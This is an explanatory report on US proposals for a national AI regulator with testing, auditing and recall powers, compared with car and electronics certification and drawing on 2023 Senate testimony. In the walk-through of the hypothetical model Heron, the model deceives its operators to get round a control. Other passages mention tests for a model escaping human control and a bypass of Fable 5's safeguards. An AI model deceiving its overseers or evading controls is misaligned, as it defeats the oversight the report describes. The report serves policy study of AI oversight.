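# Proposals for a National AI Regulator with Testing and Auditing Powers, Modelled on Product Certification

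## What would a national AI regulator with testing and auditing powers do?

A national AI regulator with testing and auditing powers would examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them, and could act when it found a danger. The United States has no such regulator. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to create one inside the Commerce Department, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

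Supporters want AI to be vetted before it reaches the public, as the country already does with other hazardous goods. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, cites cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents. Critics answer that nobody yet knows how to check a general-purpose AI model, whereas a brake inspector knows what to measure.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Fable 5, which Anthropic offered in 2026. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters use a proxy, usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that its co-author Lori Trahan has since revised, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the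 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same threshold and adds a second condition of $100 million in training spending over the past year, so that the rules cover only a few rich developers. ARI concedes that computing power will become a worse proxy for capability as better algorithms let later models do as much with less, and it wants the regulator to eventually switch to a definition based on what models can do.

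Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before releasing it to users. A developer might, for example, give biologists two weeks before launch to see whether the model will help them make a pathogen. Some proposals call for earlier testing. ARI counts a company's own use of a model as deployment, arguing that a model can become dangerously capable inside the company well before any customer sees it.

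In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the model, or the company's practices and claims, against stated criteria. For example, if a developer says it guards its models against theft, an auditor might check the locks, the access logs and the staff who hold the keys.

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a written standard, and different parties can issue it. A private laboratory may do so, as with the safety mark on a toaster. Under self-certification, the maker issues the statement and the authority checks only afterwards. American carmakers certify this way that their cars meet federal safety standards, so Sexton's example of the car is less exact than it sounds. Europe instead requires type approval for cars, which means a government authority must approve a design before the maker may sell any cars built to it.

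A licensing regime goes further and forbids an activity without the regulator's permission, as American law does with running a nuclear power plant. A recall takes back or disables a product already in use, as when a carmaker calls in vehicles with faulty airbags.

### One model's path through the regime

A hypothetical large American company is about to train a model called Heron. The regulatory process described here combines several proposals, since no single one includes every step.

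The regulator first has to learn that Heron exists. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangers the company looks for and what it does if it finds them. ARI would have each company state in its framework how it tests for a given risk, which result triggers a response and when it tells federal authorities. The regulator would therefore need the power to compel registration and to set the framework's minimum contents. Without the power over contents, it could hold a company only to the promises that company chose to make.

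During training the company runs its own tests. These include capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the model's safeguards or make it behave badly. ARI's list of compulsory test subjects covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research itself. Suppose the results show that Heron is unremarkable in biology but can break into a poorly defended corporate network without human help. The company's engineers know this weeks before any official does. To learn what they know, the regulator must be able to prescribe tests, demand the full results and penalise false reporting.

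The next checks come from outsiders, whose work ARI divides between evaluation teams, who test the model, and an oversight team, who review the company's safety practices much as the Federal Reserve's resident supervisors examine the largest banks. Each team can catch what the other would miss. The evaluators may find that Heron crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while the oversight team may find that nobody ever ran the test.

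The oversight team must also judge whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let private firms help check compliance, but it would permanently leave judgments of adequacy to the government because they inform the next round of rules. The most important power at this stage is access to the model and to unedited records. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the very largest developers to hire private verifiers and given those verifiers such access "at any time."

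Under a licensing regime, the company cannot release Heron until the regulator approves it. Under most other designs, the company can release Heron unless an official blocks it. Either way, the official needs a standard to apply, and the drafts' standards are less precise than a crash-test score. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers were to judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk far enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The Act defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A verifier would therefore have to estimate the risk of a rare event and weigh it against benefits that nobody has yet seen.

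Suppose the regulator clears Heron with conditions. Sexton favours a tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model first and can repair the flaws it finds. The company also publishes a report on Heron's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, with trade secrets and security details blacked out. The regulator needs authority to attach conditions and require publication.

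Two months later Heron, working as an agent on the company's own systems, deceives its operators to get round a control. This could count as a "critical safety incident" under the July FRONTIER Act, a category that also includes theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and actual catastrophic harm. The company must report it, so the regulator needs a reporting duty backed by penalties. ARI also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and a right to open a special examination when a report or tip gives cause. Reporting can fail if the definitions are unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

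If the danger is pressing, the regulator restricts or recalls Heron. Under ARI's proposal, a senior official's order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court must see substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The July FRONTIER Act allowed the Commerce Secretary to issue longer orders, with a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and defying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, a recall means cutting off access. If the company had published Heron's weights for anyone to download, the order would bind the company but would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

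### Three choices that separate the proposals

Almost every proposal contains some of these steps. The proposals differ in when the check happens, who carries it out, and what happens after a failure.

A check before release can prevent irreversible harm, but it makes every launch wait for an official. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, acknowledges the problem of delay, since developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A check after release causes less delay and uses evidence from real use, but it relies on the first failures being small. A design between these two requires extensive oversight but no decision on whether a model may be released. Sexton criticises the July FRONTIER Act because it never required anyone, public or private, to make that decision before launch. Of the three proposals current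 in December 2026, Hashim and colleagues describe only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. There is also disagreement about what "before release" should mean. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally.

The developer, the government or a government-approved private body could do the testing. American bills call such a private body an independent verification organization. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private verifiers. Government testers can see classified intelligence about threats more easily, but they answer to politicians. Private verifiers are more independent of the White House, but they are paid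 by the companies they judge, and Sexton warns that a badly designed scheme would turn them into rubber stamps.

The consequences of failing a check range from mild to severe. The regulator may only publish the result, leaving customers, investors and journalists to react. It may fine the company; the July FRONTIER Act set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its transparency and verification duties. The law may let injured people sue, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Or the government may block the model. A bill can combine several of these consequences, and which ones it includes matters more than whether it calls testing "mandatory", because a compulsory test that leads only to a published report is a disclosure rule, however demanding the test.

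The Institute for Security and Technology found a gap of this sort in a framework it commented on in June 2026. The framework's central requirement was a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block deployment, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the evaluator has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

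### CAISI, a testing centre without a regulator's powers

The evaluator in that framework was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Most American proposals build on it. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed more or less the same.

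On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The body's name changed as a result, and by 12 October Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The older acronym, CAISI, is still common, and Hashim and colleagues used it in December.

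NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The page lists no power to demand a model, inspect a company or stop a release.

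CAISI lacks the powers a regulator would have over Heron. It could test Heron well, perhaps better than anyone else outside the company, but it would learn of Heron only if the company chose to contact it, and it would see only what the company chose to show. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company and other agencies but could not force the company to act. The company could also leave if it disliked the questions, which it could not do with a regulator. Lutnick intended companies' participation to be voluntary. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying of AI models in 2025, "We're not going to regulate it."

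The centre's legal basis is also weak. As of June 2026, the Commerce Secretary had created it but it had no statute of its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That month a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make it a regulator. The Great American AI Act, another draft from that month, would have formally established CAISI and let it license private verifiers. The centre's own guidelines and standards would still have been voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

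The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not supply the missing powers either. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but does not require anything of them. Under one clause, which the Center for American Progress quotes, the relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

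On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government nevertheless used an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, it acted after another company told administration officials that it had found a way around the model's safeguards, not after any systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. The Center for American Progress considers this and other steps since April 2026 to be a de facto licensing regime, and Sexton's case for a statute rests largely on the same episode.

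## How are cars and electronics certified?

A call for AI models to be "tested like cars" could mean either American self-certification or European type approval. Electronics are certified in other ways, and private companies do most of the testing.

### Two ways to approve a car

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal vehicle safety standards, which cover parts from brake hoses to roofs. A company that starts building cars has 30 days to tell the agency who it is and what it makes. Once it has labeled a vehicle as meeting every standard that applies, it can sell that vehicle without NHTSA seeing it first. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), the agency doesn't certify vehicles, and the maker must exercise "reasonable care" before certifying its own.

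The maker largely decides what reasonable care involves. Each standard sets a minimum level of performance and describes a test procedure, but NHTSA (2020) explained that the procedure governs the agency's own checks. A maker may rely on simulations or different tests. It may even certify a vehicle that the agency could not test using its procedure, such as a driverless one with no brake pedal for a test driver to press.

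NHTSA's compliance office tests new vehicles at random once they are on sale, and buys them from dealers so that the maker cannot supply a specially prepared one. If a car fails, the maker must issue a recall, notifying the owners and providing a remedy. The same duty applies to a dangerous defect that breaks no standard, so the agency can act on hazards that its rule-writers did not foresee. A maker that fails to report a fault can be fined up to $27,168 per violation. The Congressional Research Service (2021) put the completion rate for recalls between 2010 and 2014 at 67%, so about a third of the affected vehicles went unrepaired.

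In Europe, a carmaker applies to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, for approval of a model. A testing company designated by the authority then tests examples of the model or watches the carmaker test them. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved design. One country's approval is valid across the EU, and nobody can register the car without approval, according to *Type approval for vehicles*, a page from the German carmakers' association (VDA).

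Each system has a weakness. A dangerous American model may be on the road for months before the government tests it, and a European authority bases its decision on a few cars that the manufacturer provided. The United States also uses both methods on the same vehicle. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a model's emissions before sale, but the brakes need no such government approval.

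### A wireless router's path to the shop

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates Wi-Fi routers sold in the United States because a badly built one could interfere with other people's radio signals. It applies different procedures to two parts of the router. The digital circuitry gives off only stray radio noise, so a company can use a supplier's declaration, which means it tests the circuitry in any laboratory that keeps proper records and writes a statement of compliance, without filing anything. The transmitter emits radio waves on purpose and could do more harm, so it needs certification, which the FCC describes as its most rigorous procedure.

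The FCC's *Approval Guide* sets out the steps for certifying a router. The company works out which rules apply and has an accredited, FCC-recognised laboratory test the router. It registers with the FCC and obtains a code that identifies its products. Then it sends the test results and technical documents to a telecommunication certification body, a private firm that decides whether the router complies. If it does, the firm issues a grant of certification and the supporting information goes into an FCC database. The company labels the router, adds the compliance details to the manual and can begin selling. If it later changes the design, it may need further approval.

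In 2023, 39 certification bodies issued 33,925 authorisations, according to the FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024), and they must retest at least 5% of the radio devices they approve. Basic testing costs $400 to $1,300 at a Chinese laboratory and $3,000 to $4,000 at an American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from certifying electronics*.

The supervision is thin, however. In FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), agency staff acknowledged that most follow-up tests take place at the laboratory that first tested the device, and asked whether some devices should be tested "out of the box" instead of in a test mode supplied by the manufacturer. Three weeks later the agency took action against a Chinese laboratory that had admitted submitting falsified reports. According to FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman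 Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026), 33 product approvals had apparently relied on identical test reports, often for different products. The certification bodies had evidently accepted the reports. By then the FCC had refused or withdrawn recognition of 23 other laboratories, but because of their ties to foreign adversaries. In April the FCC (2026) had also proposed to phase out laboratories in any country that lacks a reciprocal testing agreement with the United States.

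Even an honest grant shows only that the router stays within limits on its radio emissions. It gives little assurance that a hacker cannot take the router over. In March the FCC (2026) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made consumer routers, after a group of executive branch agencies judged that they posed unacceptable risks to national security. The FCC based the decision on where a company built its products, and no router had failed a test. Companies could apply to the military or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption. Asus, a Taiwanese maker, received one for its entire consumer range, according to Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up*.

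Shops could keep selling router models that were already approved. Those routers still needed software updates, some to fix security flaws, and the FCC issued a waiver allowing updates until at least January 2029, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Routers to the Covered List*.

None of this shows that the router's power adapter will not start a fire. For that, the company goes to a private laboratory such as UL, which began testing electrical goods in 1894 with money from fire insurers. UL tests samples against published standards for shock and fire, lets the maker use its mark, and sends inspectors to the factory to check that the maker is still building what UL tested. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises UL and its competitors, and requires approval from one of them for most electrical equipment in workplaces. No general federal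 law requires the mark on an adapter for the home, but many retailers and local electrical codes do.

To sell the same router in Europe, the company attaches the letters CE to declare that the product meets EU law. It carries out a conformity assessment, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and keeps the papers in case national inspectors ask for them. It can usually do all this without an outside body if it follows the official European standards in full. Otherwise, it may need an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. Europe therefore requires prior approval for cars but mostly lets router makers declare their own compliance. America does the reverse, letting carmakers certify their own compliance with safety rules but requiring outside certification of a router's transmitter.

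### Why a crash test works

In one of the main American crash tests, a car runs straight into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour with belted dummies, fitted with sensors, in the front seats. With a dummy the size of an average man, the car fails if the chest decelerates at more than 60 times the force of gravity, the ribs compress by more than 63 millimetres, the load on either thigh bone exceeds 10 kilonewtons, or the head injury criterion exceeds 700.

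That last number comes from a formula:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average head acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time is in seconds. The score is the formula's highest value over any stretch of the crash lasting up to 15 milliseconds. Because of the exponent, a short, violent blow scores higher than a longer, milder one with the same change of speed. An average head acceleration of about 74 g over the full 15 milliseconds would put the score at the limit.

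The test is useful because the hazard is well defined. Engineers know that people die when their heads and chests stop too suddenly, and decades of laboratory work have connected the dummy's readings with injuries to human bodies. The 1966 law also requires standards to be "stated in objective terms", so the regulations specify the barrier, the dummy and the position of the seat, and two laboratories that crash the same model should get similar results. The agency sets the pass mark before the maker builds the car, so engineers can design to it and officials can enforce it without judging whether the car is safe enough.

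Certification also depends on the tested sample representing the units on sale. This is reasonable for cars, because a factory builds thousands of nearly identical ones and testers can learn a good deal about the rest by wrecking one. The product must then stay much as it was when tested. A car's steel frame does, apart from rust and repairs, but a router's maker keeps changing its software. The FCC's waiver for updates shows that one-time approval suits such products poorly.

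Even a car that meets all five conditions has passed only the crash tests that somebody chose to run. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has exposed this limit more than once. In 1995 it began rating cars in a 40-mile-per-hour crash that struck only part of the front. In 2012 it added a harsher version in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, as when a driver clips a tree. Eight of the first 11 cars tested, all upmarket models that were legal to sell, received one of the two lowest ratings.

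Carmakers redesigned their vehicles and the scores improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger's side. Of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings for protecting the driver, only one protected the passenger as well. Some carmakers had strengthened the driver's side, which the original test struck, and neglected the passenger's side.

The institute cannot keep a car off the market, and neither can NHTSA's consumer ratings, which date from 1979 and, according to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*, gained their five-star scale in 1993. Both work by publishing results that buyers can compare. The redesigns after 2012 are good evidence that publicity can change how an industry behaves when the results are easy to understand.

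### How many lives the standards saved

The United States had more than 20 million cars by the end of the 1920s, but no federal safety standards for them until about four decades later. Congress passed the vehicle safety law in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader accused carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* of neglecting their customers' safety, and the first standards followed in February 1967. By then, crashes were killing about 39,000 people a year in cars and light trucks.

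In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 through 2012. Kahane started with the people who had died and calculated how many more would have died without the equipment. In one example, 381 drivers died in frontal collisions while wearing seat belts, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier studies, which compared cars built just before and just after a device was introduced, had found that air bags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so about 510 drivers (381 ÷ 0.747) would have died without air bags. Belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts as well the figure rises to 879. The steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so 1,000 drivers would have died without any of the three devices, which together saved 619. Kahane applied the same method to the national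 records of fatal crashes, year by year, for every major safety device.

The calculation assumes that the same crashes would have happened without the equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks. To the extent that he was right, the model counts some people as saved from crashes that the equipment helped to cause. Kahane also included equipment that makers installed before any rule required it, so the total measures the effect of the technology, which is larger than the effect of the law.

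Certified equipment also had to be used to save lives. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) attributes 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, to seat belts. Most cars had belts by the early 1980s, but many people did not wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, the steepest climb in the record, as states began requiring people to buckle up.

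In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA later extended the count, crediting its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. In a more careful analysis, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, agency researchers Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separated equipment that makers adopted voluntarily from equipment they installed because of a federal requirement. They attributed 63% of the net monetary benefits to the requirements. They estimated that all the equipment, voluntary and required, cost about $1 trillion over the 52 years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, including the value of longer and healthier lives.

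The injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson made a much larger estimate, which Jensen reported for the news organisation FairWarning: 5.8 million deaths averted from 1968 through 2015. That figure covers road safety policies of every kind, including the enforcement of drunk-driving laws, so it does not measure the effect of vehicle certification. The case for the standards does not depend on it, because even half of Kahane's total would be about 300,000 lives saved.

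### The Volkswagen emissions case

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The engineers attached portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens passed on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

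Regulators had fixed the laboratory test's driving pattern second by second. This made the test repeatable, but it also let Volkswagen's engineers predict what the car's sensors would read during a test. They wrote software that tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for instance, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. In ordinary driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

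For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In December 2014 it began a recall, but the cars still polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. California's engineers kept testing, and California and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide carried the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back and repairing cars.

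Approval before sale failed on both continents: the EPA had certified Volkswagen's American models, and European authorities had approved the European ones. Outsiders found the problem by measuring cars in real use, and Volkswagen confessed because regulators could withhold its next approval. Either the measurements or that power might not have been enough alone, since the university's results were public from May 2014 and Volkswagen spent the next 16 months explaining them away.

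The affair was especially embarrassing for Europe, where approval before sale was supposed to be the safeguard. Bourguignon, of the European Parliament's research service, wrote that the case highlighted weaknesses in how countries applied the type-approval rules. A carmaker could choose which national authority to apply to, and it paid the company that did the testing. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a review had already concluded in 2013 that type approval needed market surveillance, meaning checks on vehicles after they go on sale.

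That regulation added those checks when it took effect in September 2020. Each country must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. Europe still requires approval before sale, but it now also tests cars afterwards, similar to the American practice.

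Since September 2017 the EU has also required new models to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable instruments like those the West Virginia engineers used. Software cannot easily identify a road test, because the route, traffic and weather differ each time. These differences also make the results vary more than they do on rollers. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give carmakers time to adapt.

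## Who first proposed such a regulator, and on what grounds?

American lawyers were designing a federal agency for intelligent machines in 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they disagreed about how much power it needed. Senators and company executives took up the same question in 2023.

### Three early designs

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Calo complained that the federal government was splitting one technology among separate agencies. Aviation officials dealt with drones, highway officials with driverless cars and the Food and Drug Administration with surgical robots, and none of them had enough people who understood the software. When drivers reported that their Toyotas were speeding up on their own, highway officials had to borrow NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics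 were at fault. Calo's commission would have permanently employed software experts, funded research and advised other agencies, lawmakers and courts, but at least at first it would not have approved or banned anything.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems but let companies sell uncertified ones. A company seeking certification would test its system and submit the results. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system hurt someone, the company would be liable however careful it had been, and the victim could collect the full damages from any of the firms that designed, built or sold it.

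Scherer stopped short of a ban on uncertified products because AI is hard to police in advance. A few people in different countries can write the software in ordinary offices, which are easier to hide than a car factory. Liability doesn't require the government to find every project first, but it deters poorly when the damages could far exceed what the company can pay.

Andrew Tutt, also a lawyer, went furthest. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt argued that courts could not cope with software whose behaviour even its makers struggle to predict or explain. The proposed agency would sort algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, and could impose disclosure rules and limits on use. It could also keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Tutt modelled the agency on the FDA because medicines pose a similar problem. Doctors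 often do not know exactly how a drug acts on the body, so regulators rely on trials of its effects.

Of these three designs, one made the regulator an adviser, one a certifier and one a gatekeeper. None of them led to a law. They were meant mostly for specialised systems, such as driverless cars and trading programs. The general-purpose chatbot, which millions of people could use for almost anything, came later, in November 2022.

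### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an AI regulator at a Senate subcommittee hearing chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records his three-part plan. A new agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from the company's computers. Independent experts would then audit whether it met the standards. Altman said that the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, and that the models of 2023 did not need them.

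Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company introduced a product to 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweighed the harms, for qualified outsiders to examine. Marcus also wanted an agency to watch products after release and recall them if necessary.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the underlying technology. She said existing agencies could do most of this, though she conceded that they lacked money and powers. Senator Lindsey Graham replied that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so officials could not tell from a rule about uses which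 models to worry about.

Senator Cory Booker argued that Congress should act on AI because several federal agencies already regulate cars, an equally transformative technology. The comparison supports having regulators but does not settle whether they should approve products before sale. The history of American car safety shows that this is a separate choice.

The witnesses who wanted an agency also saw risks in creating one. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He said expensive rules might keep out small companies while changing little else. Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, expected the companies' scientists to "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and expertise.

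Altman's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), described what OpenAI already did voluntarily. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and outside experts had tried to get it to produce false, hateful and weapons-related material. But Altman wrote that no company could anticipate every abuse or failure, and that learning from real use was vital to safety. OpenAI therefore released models gradually to larger groups. That policy is hard to reconcile with a licence that depends on knowing the dangers beforehand.

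### Amodei's testimony

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including a promise to test their models. Blumenthal's subcommittee met again four days later. He praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the transcript in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the seven companies, came to the hearing to ask for a law.

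Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began with a forecast based on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the models of the day could supply parts of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check it from the public record.

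The first of Amodei's three recommendations was to protect the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models that thieves might copy from companies' servers. The second was a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models. Amodei compared the models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused. He argued that each new model should therefore have to pass safety tests, both during development and before its release to customers or the public.

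Testers would examine a model at regular checkpoints during training, so that the company could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. Threats to national security would come first, such as help with biological attacks, hacking or the misuse of radioactive material. Other tests could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. Testers could also begin to measure whether an autonomous system could escape human control, as the nonprofit Alignment Research Center was already trying to measure. In the hearing, Amodei added that outside organisations and the government's security experts should carry out some of the tests.

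The White House commitments bound only the companies that had volunteered and set no pass mark. Amodei suggested that Congress make the tests compulsory for all models and forbid the release of any model that failed. His proposal is closer to European type approval, or to US aircraft certification, than to the US system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Amodei also acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, because developers found it hard to control their models even when they put safety first. He wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", but hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to release a powerful model safely.

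The third recommendation was to fund better measurement, because the science of testing and auditing AI was "in its infancy" and far less developed than for airplanes and automobiles. It was hard to discover everything harmful a model could do without releasing it widely. Amodei wanted NIST to oversee the regime because measurement and evaluation are its job. He also wanted money for the proposed National AI Research Resource, which could support work on testing in the public interest. NIST had the right expertise but no history of banning products, so Congress would have had to give it new powers or pair it with an agency that had them.

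The second and third recommendations are in tension. A law that requires models to pass tests is only as good as the tests, and Amodei had just told Congress that good ones did not exist. He acknowledged in the hearing that without the ability to measure risk, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He expected that at least once a model would pass its tests and then prove unsafe, so the regulator would also need a way to recall or modify models. He compared the moment to the first years after the invention of flight, when nobody knew what made airplanes crash. The rules should let inspectors replace a test once they learned it did not work.

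Blumenthal said testing was already uneven. For example, Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently used graduate students for the same task. Amodei agreed that testers should be highly qualified, but thought a self-correcting process mattered more than any fixed requirement.

Amodei did not want to wait for the science to mature, because he expected serious biological risks by 2025 or 2026. He would accept either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones, as long as Congress moved fast. Anthropic also stood to gain from rules that a well-funded laboratory could meet but a start-up could not, which is one reason to judge the proposal on its merits and give little weight to a company's willingness to be regulated. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei was still likening AI to automobiles, aviation and pharmaceuticals three years later, when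 Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation.

### Russell and Bengio

The other two witnesses in July were academics. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the burden of proof should fall on the company. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* says that the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches rests on the same principle, that the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and if it cannot, "so be it". Russell wanted the government to license providers and register their systems, and he supported a new agency because Congress could not rewrite a statute every time the technology changed.

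Russell then admitted that nobody knew how to write the most important criterion, a rule that would prohibit exactly those systems that threatened human survival. He proposed starting with conduct that officials could recognise, although avoiding such conduct would not prove a system safe. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers, helped with biological weapons or defamed real people would have to leave the market.

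Russell argued in the hearing that compulsory recall would also lead companies to fund research that the government could not afford. He said that investment in start-ups pursuing human-level AI was about $10 billion a month, around ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. If a company had to keep its product off the market until it could show that a fault would never recur, it would have a strong reason to spend some of that money on understanding its own system. The argument works for faults that appear early and do limited damage, but not for a first failure that is itself a catastrophe.

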